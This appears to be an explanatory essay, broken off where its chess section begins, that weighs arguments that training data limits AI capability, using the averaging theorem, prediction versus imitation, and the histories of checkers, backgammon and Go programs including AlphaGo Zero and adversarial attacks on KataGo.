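# The track record of arguments that training data sets a ceiling on AI capability

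## What the argument claims and how to score it

Most artificial intelligence systems learn from data, such as recorded games, web pages or laboratory measurements. A training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs fit that data. A ceiling argument is the claim that such a system cannot do better than its training data, or than the people who produced that data. People have applied it to game-playing programs for decades, and more recently to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It remains common. In the summer of 2026, a newsletter writer tried to rebut it in AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, and admitted to having long been confused about it.

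The argument applies most strongly to imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce the choices recorded in examples, such as expert moves or human text. Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, is a form of imitation learning. The model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text from the tokens before it. Developers track its progress by the pretraining loss, the average error of those predictions on text kept out of training.

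Other methods depend less on copying, or not at all. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a higher score. Self-play is RL in which a system plays against copies of itself. Search means examining many possible continuations before choosing a move or an answer. All of these need some way to tell good results from bad, and they work most smoothly with an automatic check, which is a program that determines whether an answer is right, for example by applying the rules of a game, running software tests or verifying a proof. The usual measure of skill in games is the Elo rating, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games and a 400-point lead about 91%.

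### Quality, coverage and quantity

People who speak of a ceiling may mean any of three things, and the evidence against one often leaves the others alone.

In the quality version of the argument, a copy is no better than what it copies. In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever granted that the idea has surface appeal, since if a model learns to predict what people do, it seems that "you can only copy people" (Patel's transcript, *Ilya Sutskever*). He then disputed it, for reasons discussed below.

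The coverage version holds that a system learns nothing about what its data omits. Coverage means how fully the training data represents the situations a system will meet. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the whole process of collecting training data to a camera pointed at the world, and concludes that nobody can get information out of a model if the camera had no way to pick it up. This is plainly right for some facts, such as the number on a slip of paper in a sealed envelope, which no amount of training on web text will reveal. It is much less plain for facts that follow from other facts, since a model that has learned to add can produce sums that nobody wrote down. Much of the dispute in any field is about which kind of fact the field mostly consists of.

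Another version of the argument holds that progress stops when the data runs out. The research group AI Impacts lists an early example, from the psychologist Gary Marcus in 2018, in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*. According to its summary, Marcus argued that training a system to human level with current methods would take more data than anyone could generate or acquire. Sutskever told Patel that text would run out one day, and that developers would then need other ways to train. It is therefore possible to expect a data shortage without expecting progress to stop.

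Training data can be plentiful and varied but poor in quality, like a billion chess games between beginners, or high in quality but scarce and narrow, like a few hundred perfectly played openings.

### The averaging bound

Of the three, the quality version has the best theoretical support, because in its strongest form it is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove it for the following setting. There are *k* experts. Each question in the training data carries an answer from one of them, picked at random with equal chances. Write *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*) for the probability that expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*. The model learns by minimising cross-entropy, the same measure of misfit that pretraining uses. Give it unlimited data and the capacity to represent any pattern, and the best it can do by that measure is to reproduce the average of the experts:

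*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*)

Now let *R* be the average reward that a set of answers earns, for instance the share of right ones. *R* is linear in the probabilities, which means that the reward of an average is the average of the rewards:

*R*(*f̄*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*f*ᵢ) ≤ max *R*(*f*ᵢ)

A perfect imitator of several experts cannot outscore the best of them, because its score is an average of theirs and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If one expert is right 60% of the time and another 80%, an imitator that answers like each of them half the time is right 70% of the time. More data would not raise its score, because the proof already assumes an infinite supply, and neither would a bigger network. In its 2017 paper on the Go program AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind warned that expert data might impose a ceiling of this general kind.

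The theorem is correct, but its usefulness for forecasting depends on how well its assumptions hold in practice, and two of them are fairly easy to violate.

One of them concerns how the model picks its answers. The bound applies to a model that gives each answer in proportion to its learned probability. Developers can change this with the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors its most probable output. Near zero, it always picks the top one. Zhang and colleagues show that a low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Whether the vote helps depends on the kind of errors the experts make. If the 60% expert and the 80% expert answer yes-or-no questions and each errs at random, the right answer has 70% of the probability on every question, and a model at temperature zero is always right. If instead each expert is consistently wrong about particular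 questions, the vote is tied where they disagree and wrong where they share a mistake, so the model stays at 70%.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the favourable case, in which experts' errors are independent. They invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each believed a mixture of true and false facts about it, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, accuracy in these experiments stayed close to the experts' own, as the theorem requires. Real people's errors are not independent, because people share misconceptions. Zhang and colleagues, whose chess models outplayed the people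 they learned from in some cases but not others, call a model's advantage over its sources "denoising of errors" and say it gives no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

The second weak assumption is that every expert writes equally often on every subject. In fact, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. If a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, each scores 60% on a test split evenly between the fields. If each supplies nine-tenths of the text on their own subject, a plain imitator at temperature 1 is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time, which beats both experts without any voting. Abreu and colleagues give the general condition for two experts *a* and *b*. For each test question, they multiply how much better *a* is than *b* by how much more often *a* writes about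 it, and the average of these products must be positive. This means that people must tend to write about what they know. Where amateurs write more than specialists, the average product is negative and the imitator scores below the experts' plain average.

Another proposed route is for the model to combine facts from different people. If one expert knows where a person was born and another knows who governs that town, a model that has learned both facts may be able to name the governor of the person's birthplace, which neither expert could. This is also a small exception to the coverage version of the argument, since the answer appears nowhere in the data.

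All of these routes produce a generalist better than any one contributor. That is a real gain, but still far from a discovery that would surprise every contributor. The bound also doesn't assume that the contributors are human. The web has many games played by chess engines far stronger than any person, and a model that predicted those games well would play above human level.

### Predicting a text and writing it

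The most common objection is to the picture of training as mimicry, not to the theorem. In the forum post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on the dangers of AI, points out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did. A scientist writes a results section by copying down what the instruments showed, but a model that has to predict those numbers needs some knowledge of how the experiment would turn out. The same is true of news reports and tables of market prices. Predicting which error a particular person will make also requires understanding that person's thinking, though the predictor need not be prone to the error itself.

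If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a medical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* A doctor's report breaks off just before saying whether a patient's blood ammonia was elevated or normal. The doctor read the value off a lab result, but the model has to predict it from the symptoms, and each wrong prediction adjusts the network slightly towards better medical predictions. A second page, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, uses the example of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars in the late 1500s but never found the law behind them. Training a model to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal would reward it for finding that law.

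There is decent evidence that prediction and writing are separate skills. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make a total of 18,530 guesses at the next token in ordinary web text. The participants were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was right 56% of the time. A model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters still beat every participant. Seven people guessed for about five hours and did no better than the rest. The gap was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words. This may be because the odd way models split text handicapped people on the other tokens, or because selecting whole words skewed the comparison. The study's data could not distinguish between these explanations.

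But in 2022, the models that were superhuman at this guessing game were generally worse than people at answering questions and writing code. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that a model can beat people at guessing tokens and still be poor at planning, and that part of its lead may come from a larger store of general knowledge. The reply therefore shows only that the training task does not stop rewarding improvement at the human level. It does not show that an actual network, with a finite size and a finite supply of text, gets that far, as one reader objected in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Yudkowsky's own most extreme example supports the objection. The web contains lists of large numbers with their prime factors, but he concedes that a language model will not learn to factor large numbers from them. The Brahe example has a similar problem.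 According to a note on the website, researchers who trained language models on orbital paths found that the models failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

A recent experiment comes close to testing the example of the results sections. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about the outcomes of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers that appeared after March 2025, too late for the models' training data. Fifteen models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. All these scores are low, but the best models did slightly better than the experts, which is some evidence against the view that a copy stops at the level of its sources. The experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they rated as hard to foresee and about 80% of the time on those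 they rated as easy, while the models' accuracy stayed around 20% regardless of their confidence. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. These models had also had much more training after pretraining, so the scores cannot show what imitation alone would have achieved.

### Two deeper disagreements

Information theory offers a more abstract argument for a ceiling. By its standard measures, processing data by a fixed rule adds no information, so it seems to follow that a model can contain no more structure than went into producing its data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that those measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. An unlimited observer would just run the rules, but a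 limited one cannot run them far enough and does better by learning the shapes that emerge and travel across the grid and how each behaves, none of which is stated in the rules.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is a stronger example. It learned by self-play from the rules alone. Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of information, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The rules and the training algorithm make a short program, so by this measure AlphaZero's large, superhuman network contains almost no information. Finzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure is wrong for the purpose. They propose another, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract. A rough estimate of it is the area under the training-loss curve above its final level. Their argument removes a supposed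 mathematical barrier, but they acknowledge that it does not show the extra structure will be useful for any particular task.

The other disagreement is over how a model trained to imitate people behaves when asked for something beyond its training data. Hubinger and colleagues see "no reason to believe" that a model trained purely by imitation would generalise beyond the ability of the people it imitates. They are more hopeful about models that predict the world as a whole. Such a model could produce work that nobody in its data could have produced, by predicting what a hypothetical, more capable person would write. Sutskever gave Patel much the same answer, saying that a network asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do may extrapolate. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people, because predicting them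 well means understanding the thoughts behind what they do. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a model that is predicting humans cannot exceed what some conceivable group of humans could do. They picture that group as highly capable people working under perfect conditions for perhaps five years. This ceiling is so high that it would do little to reassure people who fear very capable AI or disappoint people who want it.

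The imitator and the predictor can have the same training objective, which is to match the next token. They differ in what the network represents internally, and in 2023 neither side had much evidence about that. "No reason to believe" describes the lack of an argument, which doesn't prove a limit, and the low-temperature result of the following year supplied one narrow reason. Sutskever's extrapolation was also a conjecture.

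### Scoring a prediction

Scoring an old prediction requires knowing who made it and when, exactly what it claimed, whether it was about a particular method or AI in general, what would count as a test, and how the test came out.

How to score a ceiling argument depends mostly on whether it is about one method or about AI in general. "A network that copies expert players will level off at about their strength" is about a method, while "Computers will not surpass expert players" is about AI in general. The averaging bound supports only the claim about copying, but people often move from one claim to the other because one method tends to dominate at any given time and they take it for the whole field. A claim about a method also has to name the method. AI Impacts collected arguments that "current methods" will not reach human-level AI, but acknowledges that it never defined the phrase precisely.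 Without a precise definition, a defender of the argument can attribute any later success to a new method, and a critic can attribute the same success to the old one.

Each prediction has one of four outcomes. It **held** if someone ran a fair test and the system stayed below the stated line. It **failed** if a system of the kind described crossed the line. It **held only for the method named** if that method levelled off below the line but AI built another way crossed it. It is **untested** if nobody has run a fair test or the claim is too vague to test.

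That last outcome is common because many predictions have no date or number, and a phrase like "no smarter than the people who wrote the text" is unclear about which people it means and what they are smarter at. A claim that something will never happen can be refuted but never confirmed, so the most anyone can say is that it has held so far. Replies to the argument should be scored the same way. *If Anyone Builds It* claims that training on human text could surpass humans "in principle", which no model's disappointing performance could refute.

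Forecasts that rest on other grounds do not count, even if they turned out to be wrong. In 1997 *The New York Times* carried a prediction that superhuman Go was a hundred years away, which *If Anyone Builds It* cites as a lesson in poor intuition. But pessimists about computer Go at the time pointed to the enormous number of possible positions and the difficulty of judging them, not to training data. The same rule excludes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that human-level AI will take hundreds of years because hard fields generally do, which AI Impacts lists. It also excludes an argument that a commenter on Yudkowsky's post attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that a language model's small errors accumulate as it writes and carry it further and further from the kind of text it was trained on. That argument may be a good one, but it is about how models generate text and would apply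 however good the data was.

Any collection of these predictions assembled in 2026 is made in hindsight and will overstate how often the argument fails, because failed predictions are more entertaining to quote than sound ones and the people who dig them up mostly disagreed with them. The argument has also become harder to test, because few systems now learn only by imitating people. A reader who reviewed Yudkowsky's post called the question of what a model could do if it only ever learned to predict human text "academic in 2024", since by then developers were adding synthetic data, reinforcement learning and other kinds of training. If a system trained that way surpasses its human sources, the claim that AI can't do so is false, but the claim that imitation alone can't do so may still be true. Testing that second claim requires a system trained only to copy.

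## Backgammon and Go: copying experts compared with self-play

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, wrote one of the first programs that learned to beat its author, in this case at checkers. Before each move, the program looked several moves ahead, scored each position it could reach, and worked backwards to the move that led to the best score against good replies. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board. It always included the number of pieces on each side, plus 16 features at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel had drawn up. He didn't specify which of these features mattered, or whether each one was good or bad.

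The program learned by playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed for a whole game. Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got later by looking further ahead, and shifted weight towards the features that would have brought the two scores closer. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost a set number of games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, on the assumption that its adjustments were going wrong.

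Samuel reported in 1959 that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it after 8 to 10 hours of play. He deliberately left out standard openings and other expert knowledge. He still chose the features himself, because he had found no satisfactory way for a program to invent them. Beating the programmer is also a modest standard, since a programmer may not play well. A simpler version, which memorised about 53,000 positions with their scores, played only as well as a better-than-average novice.

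The result came up the next year in an exchange in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines, attacked the popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it" in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He pointed to checkers programs that clearly outplayed their programmers after 10 to 20 hours. He granted that they played the endgame clumsily because they kept using a strategy suited to a full board, but people who had played them saw originality in their tactics and strategy. He worried that a machine that finds strategies its designer did not foresee, and acts faster than people can follow, might do damage before anyone understands what it is doing.

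Samuel replied that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* quotes him as saying that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". This was nearly the same slogan that Wiener had rejected, and Samuel defended it even though his own program could beat him. But he was talking about intentions. He argued that any purpose a machine seems to have is either the programmer's own or follows from it by rules the programmer laid down.

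Samuel and Wiener could both be right. The rules of checkers, Samuel's list and his learning procedure determined everything the program did, yet it arrived at weights he had not supplied. The slogan had already failed in checkers as a claim about skill, but no game result could test it as a claim about whose purposes a machine serves. Wiener had once been more sceptical. According to Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Wiener believed in 1952 that computers would always be severely limited because they were so much less complex than the brain, a prediction about hardware rather than data.

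### Backgammon with a teacher

Tesauro and Sejnowski (1989) stated the ceiling argument much more clearly in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, which describes a neural network they trained to choose moves as an expert would. They wrote that a student who learns solely from a teacher's instructions "cannot surpass the teacher", except perhaps in thoroughness and endurance. They used the method anyway because programs that learned from the consequences of their own moves had so far been much less efficient at reaching a high standard.

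Gerald Tesauro, a strong player, taught the network by scoring moves in 3,202 positions from −100 for the worst to +100 for the best. He left most of the legal moves unscored. About 1,250 of the positions came from textbooks, and his scores for those tended to follow the textbook authors' opinions. He added several hundred others because the network had handled them badly.

Correcting the network was slow. In one kind of late position, it favored a move that strengthened its own side of the board when the only real chance was to hit an exposed opposing piece at once. Adding a single corrected example made no difference because so many other examples rated that type of move highly. Tesauro had to add about 20 specially made positions. The Chessprogramming wiki lists his 1988 report titled "Neural network defeats creator in backgammon match", so the network beat him at least once, though a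 single match is weak evidence of which player is better because backgammon uses dice.

His next program, Neurogammon, learned from a database of recorded expert games. Its inputs were the number of checkers at each location and some calculated features representing important expert concepts. It won the backgammon event at the first Computer Olympiad with five wins and no losses. It was the first learning program to win a tournament, according to *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989).

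### Backgammon without one

Tesauro then removed the teacher. A new network estimated White's chance of winning from any position. It played both sides, always choosing the move that looked best for the side to move, and it learned by temporal difference learning, a method that corrects each estimate towards the one that follows it. After each move the network's weights *w* change by

Δ*w* = α (*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇*Y*ₖ

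where *Y*ₜ is the estimate at step *t*, α is a small step size, and ∇*Y*ₖ is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate at step *k* fastest. The sum runs over all the steps so far. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of the next estimate. If the network rates White's chances at 60% and then, one move later, at 50%, it lowers its rating of the earlier position and, less strongly, of the positions before that. Apart from the rules, the only outside information is who won.

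The network's weights started out random, so its first games of self-play were aimless and often ran to hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game. Tesauro expected self-play to provide little more than a baseline for judging more sensible methods.

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro compared the two ways of learning by giving both kinds of network the same input, the bare board without expert features. One kind learned by self-play, for up to 200,000 games, and the other from more than 15,000 positions with expert preferences. He then played them against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program about as good as typical commercial ones.

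| Player | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|
| Network with random weights | about 1% |
| Human beginner | about 40% |
| Best expert-trained network, bare board | 59.4% |
| Intermediate human player | about 60% |
| Neurogammon | 65% |
| Best self-taught network, bare board | 66.2% |
| Best self-taught network, with Neurogammon's features | 73% |
| Human expert | about 75% |

In a match of 10,000 games, the self-taught network beat the expert-trained one 55% to 45%. It also played as well as Neurogammon, which used the expert features.

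Networks that learned from experts won 59% or 65% of their games against Gammontool, while a human expert would have won about 75%. The networks were therefore well short of any ceiling set by the experts' skill, although these results are often taken as an example of copying reaching its ceiling. The quality of the teaching is unlikely to have held them back. Tesauro suggested that the problem was the style they learned. Experts favour patient positional play, which often leads to complicated positions where both sides have built blockades, and a network that imitates this style reaches those positions without the skill to handle them. A network that learns from its own games may never discover the expert strategy, but it gets practice in the positions its own strategy leads to. Tesauro did not test this explanation separately, but if it is right, the main weakness of the expert training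 was the range of positions it covered rather than the quality of the moves it taught.

TD-Gammon, the program that made the method famous, was the self-taught network with Neurogammon's features added. Its strongest versions were therefore not free of human knowledge, any more than Samuel's program had been. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, lists its results against leading players:

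- In late 1991, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis.
- In 1992, version 2.0, which had trained for longer and searched a little way ahead, lost 7 points over 38 games at the World Cup of Backgammon.
- Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Robertie by a single point, after leading until the last game.

A later version lost to Davis again in 1998, by 8 points, according to the wiki article *TD Gammon*. The program therefore narrowly lost every one of these contests. The belief that it played better than people is based mainly on analysis of its moves. Kit Woolsey, then one of the ten best players in the world, analyzed dozens of its games and concluded that its positional judgment was far better than his own, although he could still outplay it in some technical positions. Tesauro's later paper, *Programming backgammon using self-teaching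 neural nets* (2002), ranks TD-Gammon with a shallow search above the best human players and says that at least two other neural-network programs also appeared to be superhuman.

### The opening that experts gave up

The most persuasive evidence that self-play went beyond what human experts knew is that the experts changed how they played. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving one checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. The move risks an immediate hit in the hope of building a strong position if the opponent misses. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon compared slotting with "splitting" the two rearmost checkers, which means moving one of them from the 24 point to the 23, by playing out each move many times with different dice. The results favoured splitting. A few top players tried it and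 did well in tournaments, and others copied them. Tesauro reports that by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

Using a program's own simulated games to show that its moves are good is somewhat circular. The tournament results are a partial check, since people played those games against each other.

In the final of the 1988 backgammon World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double 4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon selected a different play, using half of the roll to bring the two rear checkers forward, which players of the time would have rejected. In its simulations, this play was better by nearly a tenth of a point, a large margin at this level.

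Slotting also illustrates the averaging bound. A network that copied the experts of 1990 perfectly would have slotted, and a majority vote among them would have chosen the same play, since nearly all of them shared the mistake. Beating them on this point required information other than their opinions, which came from the results of games.

Tesauro did not assume that this would carry over to other games. The dice in backgammon lead to varied positions whatever the players do, and they help ensure that even random play eventually finishes. In a game without dice, he warned, a program might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works only against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. He also noted that the backgammon network began by learning very simple rules, such as avoiding exposed checkers, and that these already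 made it better than a typical beginner. He guessed that such rules would be worth much less in chess or Go. For years, results in Go fit his guess. Two self-taught programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level.

### What people expected of AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, before AlphaGo's match that March against Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles.

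Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He told reporters that, judging from its October games, AlphaGo was a few levels below him and had not had enough time to improve, but that the result would be hard to guess in a year or two (CTV News). On the eve of the match he was less sure of a clean sweep, because AlphaGo's algorithm might imitate human intuition to some extent. He also said that machines would beat people in the long run (Yoon, *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m.*).

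In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Toby Manning, who had refereed the match with Fan, recalled that Go players had thought programs were about ten years from professional strength. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50% chance in the coming match. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook had solved checkers in 2007, would have bet on the human.

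AlphaGo won 4–1, the score by which Lee Sedol had predicted he would win. Hardly any of these forecasts count as failed ceiling arguments. Lee judged the program by its recent games and the time left for improvement. Manning was reporting a general sense of how fast the field moved. Schaeffer came closer to a ceiling argument, since he compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, and experience had counted for a lot in chess and checkers. But he thought a year or two of further work and more computing power might close the gap, which suggests he did not believe in a ceiling.

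The only remark directly about training data came from David Silver, one of the DeepMind researchers behind AlphaGo, who said that humans have many tricks that "we're not able to train against". He offered this gap in coverage as a reason for doubt and made no prediction that could be scored, although he anticipated a real weakness.

The match did not test imitation alone either. One of AlphaGo's networks first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. A second network, trained on games the program played against itself, learned to predict the winner. AlphaGo combined the two networks in a search. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said before the match that the aim was to mimic human experts and then surpass them by learning from simulated games.

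### The 2017 sentence and the training loop

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues that introduced it, opens with reasons for avoiding expert data. Such data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and even when it is reliable, "it may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". People who argue about ceilings often return to this sentence. It applies only to systems that learn to replicate experts' decisions, and the word "may" makes the claim tentative.

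The sentence cites a single source, *Building Expert Systems*, a 1984 book by Frederick Hayes-Roth, Donald Waterman and Douglas Lenat. An expert system applies rules that programmers have collected from specialists, usually by interviewing them, so it would plausibly be limited to what the specialists could put into words. That reasoning concerns rules written by hand, and the book is much too old to contain evidence about large neural networks trained on millions of moves. DeepMind's evidence came from its own experiment with AlphaGo Zero.

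It had a single network, which started with random weights and went through the following cycle.

1. The network looks at a position and gives two outputs. One is a list of probabilities *p*, one for each possible move. The other is a number *v*, its estimate of who will win.
2. A search improves on the list. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not examined, and asks the network to evaluate that. The search favours moves that the network thought likely, moves that have turned out well so far, and moves that it has tried less often. The share of simulations that goes to each move gives a new list of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than *p*.
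3. The program chooses its move from π, and continues in the same way for both sides until the game ends. The rules then determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that *p* moves closer to π and *v* moves closer to *z*. The quantity it minimises is (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small penalty on large weights.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the job of generating games.

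The second term in step 4 is cross-entropy, as in pretraining, so in that respect AlphaGo Zero still learned by imitation. It copied π, the moves its own search had picked. Once the network had learned those moves, the search started from better suggestions and produced better moves to copy. Imitation still limited the network to the quality of the moves it copied, but those moves kept improving. This works only because the search reliably finds better moves than the network does alone, and because the rules of Go settle every game without error. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero*, their summary for a wider public, that the method is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

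The designers also dealt with the problem Tesauro had foreseen in games without dice. They added random noise to the network's suggestions at the start of each search, and for the first 30 moves the program picked its moves in proportion to π instead of always taking the top one. Both measures forced it to explore positions it would otherwise have passed over.

### The same network trained on human games

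For comparison, DeepMind trained a second network of identical design on a fixed collection of human games from KGS, an online Go server. It learned to predict the human's move and, with much less emphasis, the winner. It correctly predicted 60.4% of the human moves in games held back for testing, which was very good by the standards of the time. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted both the moves and the results better than the self-taught network did.

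The network trained on human games played better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. Both used search when they played, so the difference came from what the networks had learned. The human-trained network was still better at predicting human moves, presumably because AlphaGo Zero had stopped playing like a human. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences of professional play and later came to prefer previously unknown variations, which would have counted as mistakes for a network trained to copy human players.

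The experiment is a nearly ideal test of whether copying people or self-play works better in Go, but it has two gaps as a test of the ceiling argument. First, it shows that the program trained on human games ended up weaker than a self-taught one, but not that it ended up no stronger than the people it copied. The program also had a search to help it. Second, the amount of data differed. Self-play produced 4.9 million games in the first three days and could have produced more, while the human collection was fixed. Earlier networks trained on human games had tended to memorise the results of particular games, and DeepMind had to cut the weight on predicting the winner to a hundredth to avoid this. So a shortage of games, as well as the level of the players, may have held the program back.

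### AlphaGo Master and the value of human games

DeepMind rated all its versions in a tournament among programs, with five seconds for each move.

| Program | Start of training | Elo rating | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
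| AlphaGo Zero | Random play | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | Random play | 3,055 | |

In a comparison that made headlines, an earlier and smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training, beat AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none on a fraction of the hardware. The two programs also had different networks, so the result can't be attributed solely to AlphaGo Lee having learned from people. DeepMind separately trained several designs on the same set of games and found that a newer type of layer was worth more than 600 Elo points and that using one network instead of two was worth about 600 more. These improvements could account for most of the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

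AlphaGo Master is a much better comparison. It used the same kind of network, search and reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero, but it first learned from human games and kept some hand-made features and a few older search techniques. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. Starting from human data did not limit it to human level, though a system that only copies might be limited. DeepMind later trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, on human games first too. Developers of language models now follow pretraining on human text with reinforcement learning, though how much that adds is disputed.

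Master lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, close to the win rate of about 87% that the 327-point gap between their ratings predicts for the stronger side. Starting from human games may therefore have lastingly weakened Master, though its hand-made features, older search techniques and differences in training could explain part of the gap. Even if the human games caused the whole gap, they only reduced how far Master surpassed human players.

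The last row of the table shows how much search contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength. Without search, the network played the move it assigned the highest probability. Even after 29 million games of training to copy its own search, the network alone was rated 2,130 points lower than the network with search, and slightly lower than AlphaGo Fan.

By the scheme set out earlier, the 2017 sentence held only for the method it named, although nobody showed exactly where that method's ceiling was. The same verdict applies to Tesauro and Sejnowski's sentence, but on weaker evidence, because their method never got close to the limit they described. The broader claim, that a program that starts from human examples cannot beat the best humans, had failed by January 2017.

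### Positions that self-play missed

None of this refutes the coverage argument. A self-taught program's data still has gaps, because it contains only the kinds of positions that the program's own play leads to. AlphaGo Zero gave an early hint of this. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, long zigzag sequences of threatened captures that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in its training, after mastering much that people find harder.

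Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a more serious gap in KataGo, a freely available program that learned mainly by self-play and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained another program solely to beat it, and that program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could easily beat this attacker. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program built on KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

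Silver had worried about this kind of gap in 2016, as had Tesauro in 1995. Two copies of the same program rarely build such rings against each other, and if neither can exploit a ring, neither is penalized for building one. The gap remained in a program that had played tens of millions of games and could beat any professional in ordinary play.

KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by adding the missing positions to the training data. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others: training attackers and defenders against each other over several rounds, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some of the defences worked well against known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers, which won between 78% and 91% of their games. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on surrounding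 a ring, so the programs had learned to avoid particular examples of the trap but not to recognise it in general.

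## Chess: networks trained on the games of weaker players

DeepMind's Go experiment left open whether a network trained only to imitate people can outplay them. Chess allows a much cleaner test because Lichess, a free chess website, publishes its users' games and ratings. Researchers can train a network only on games between players below a certain rating, then measure how well it plays.

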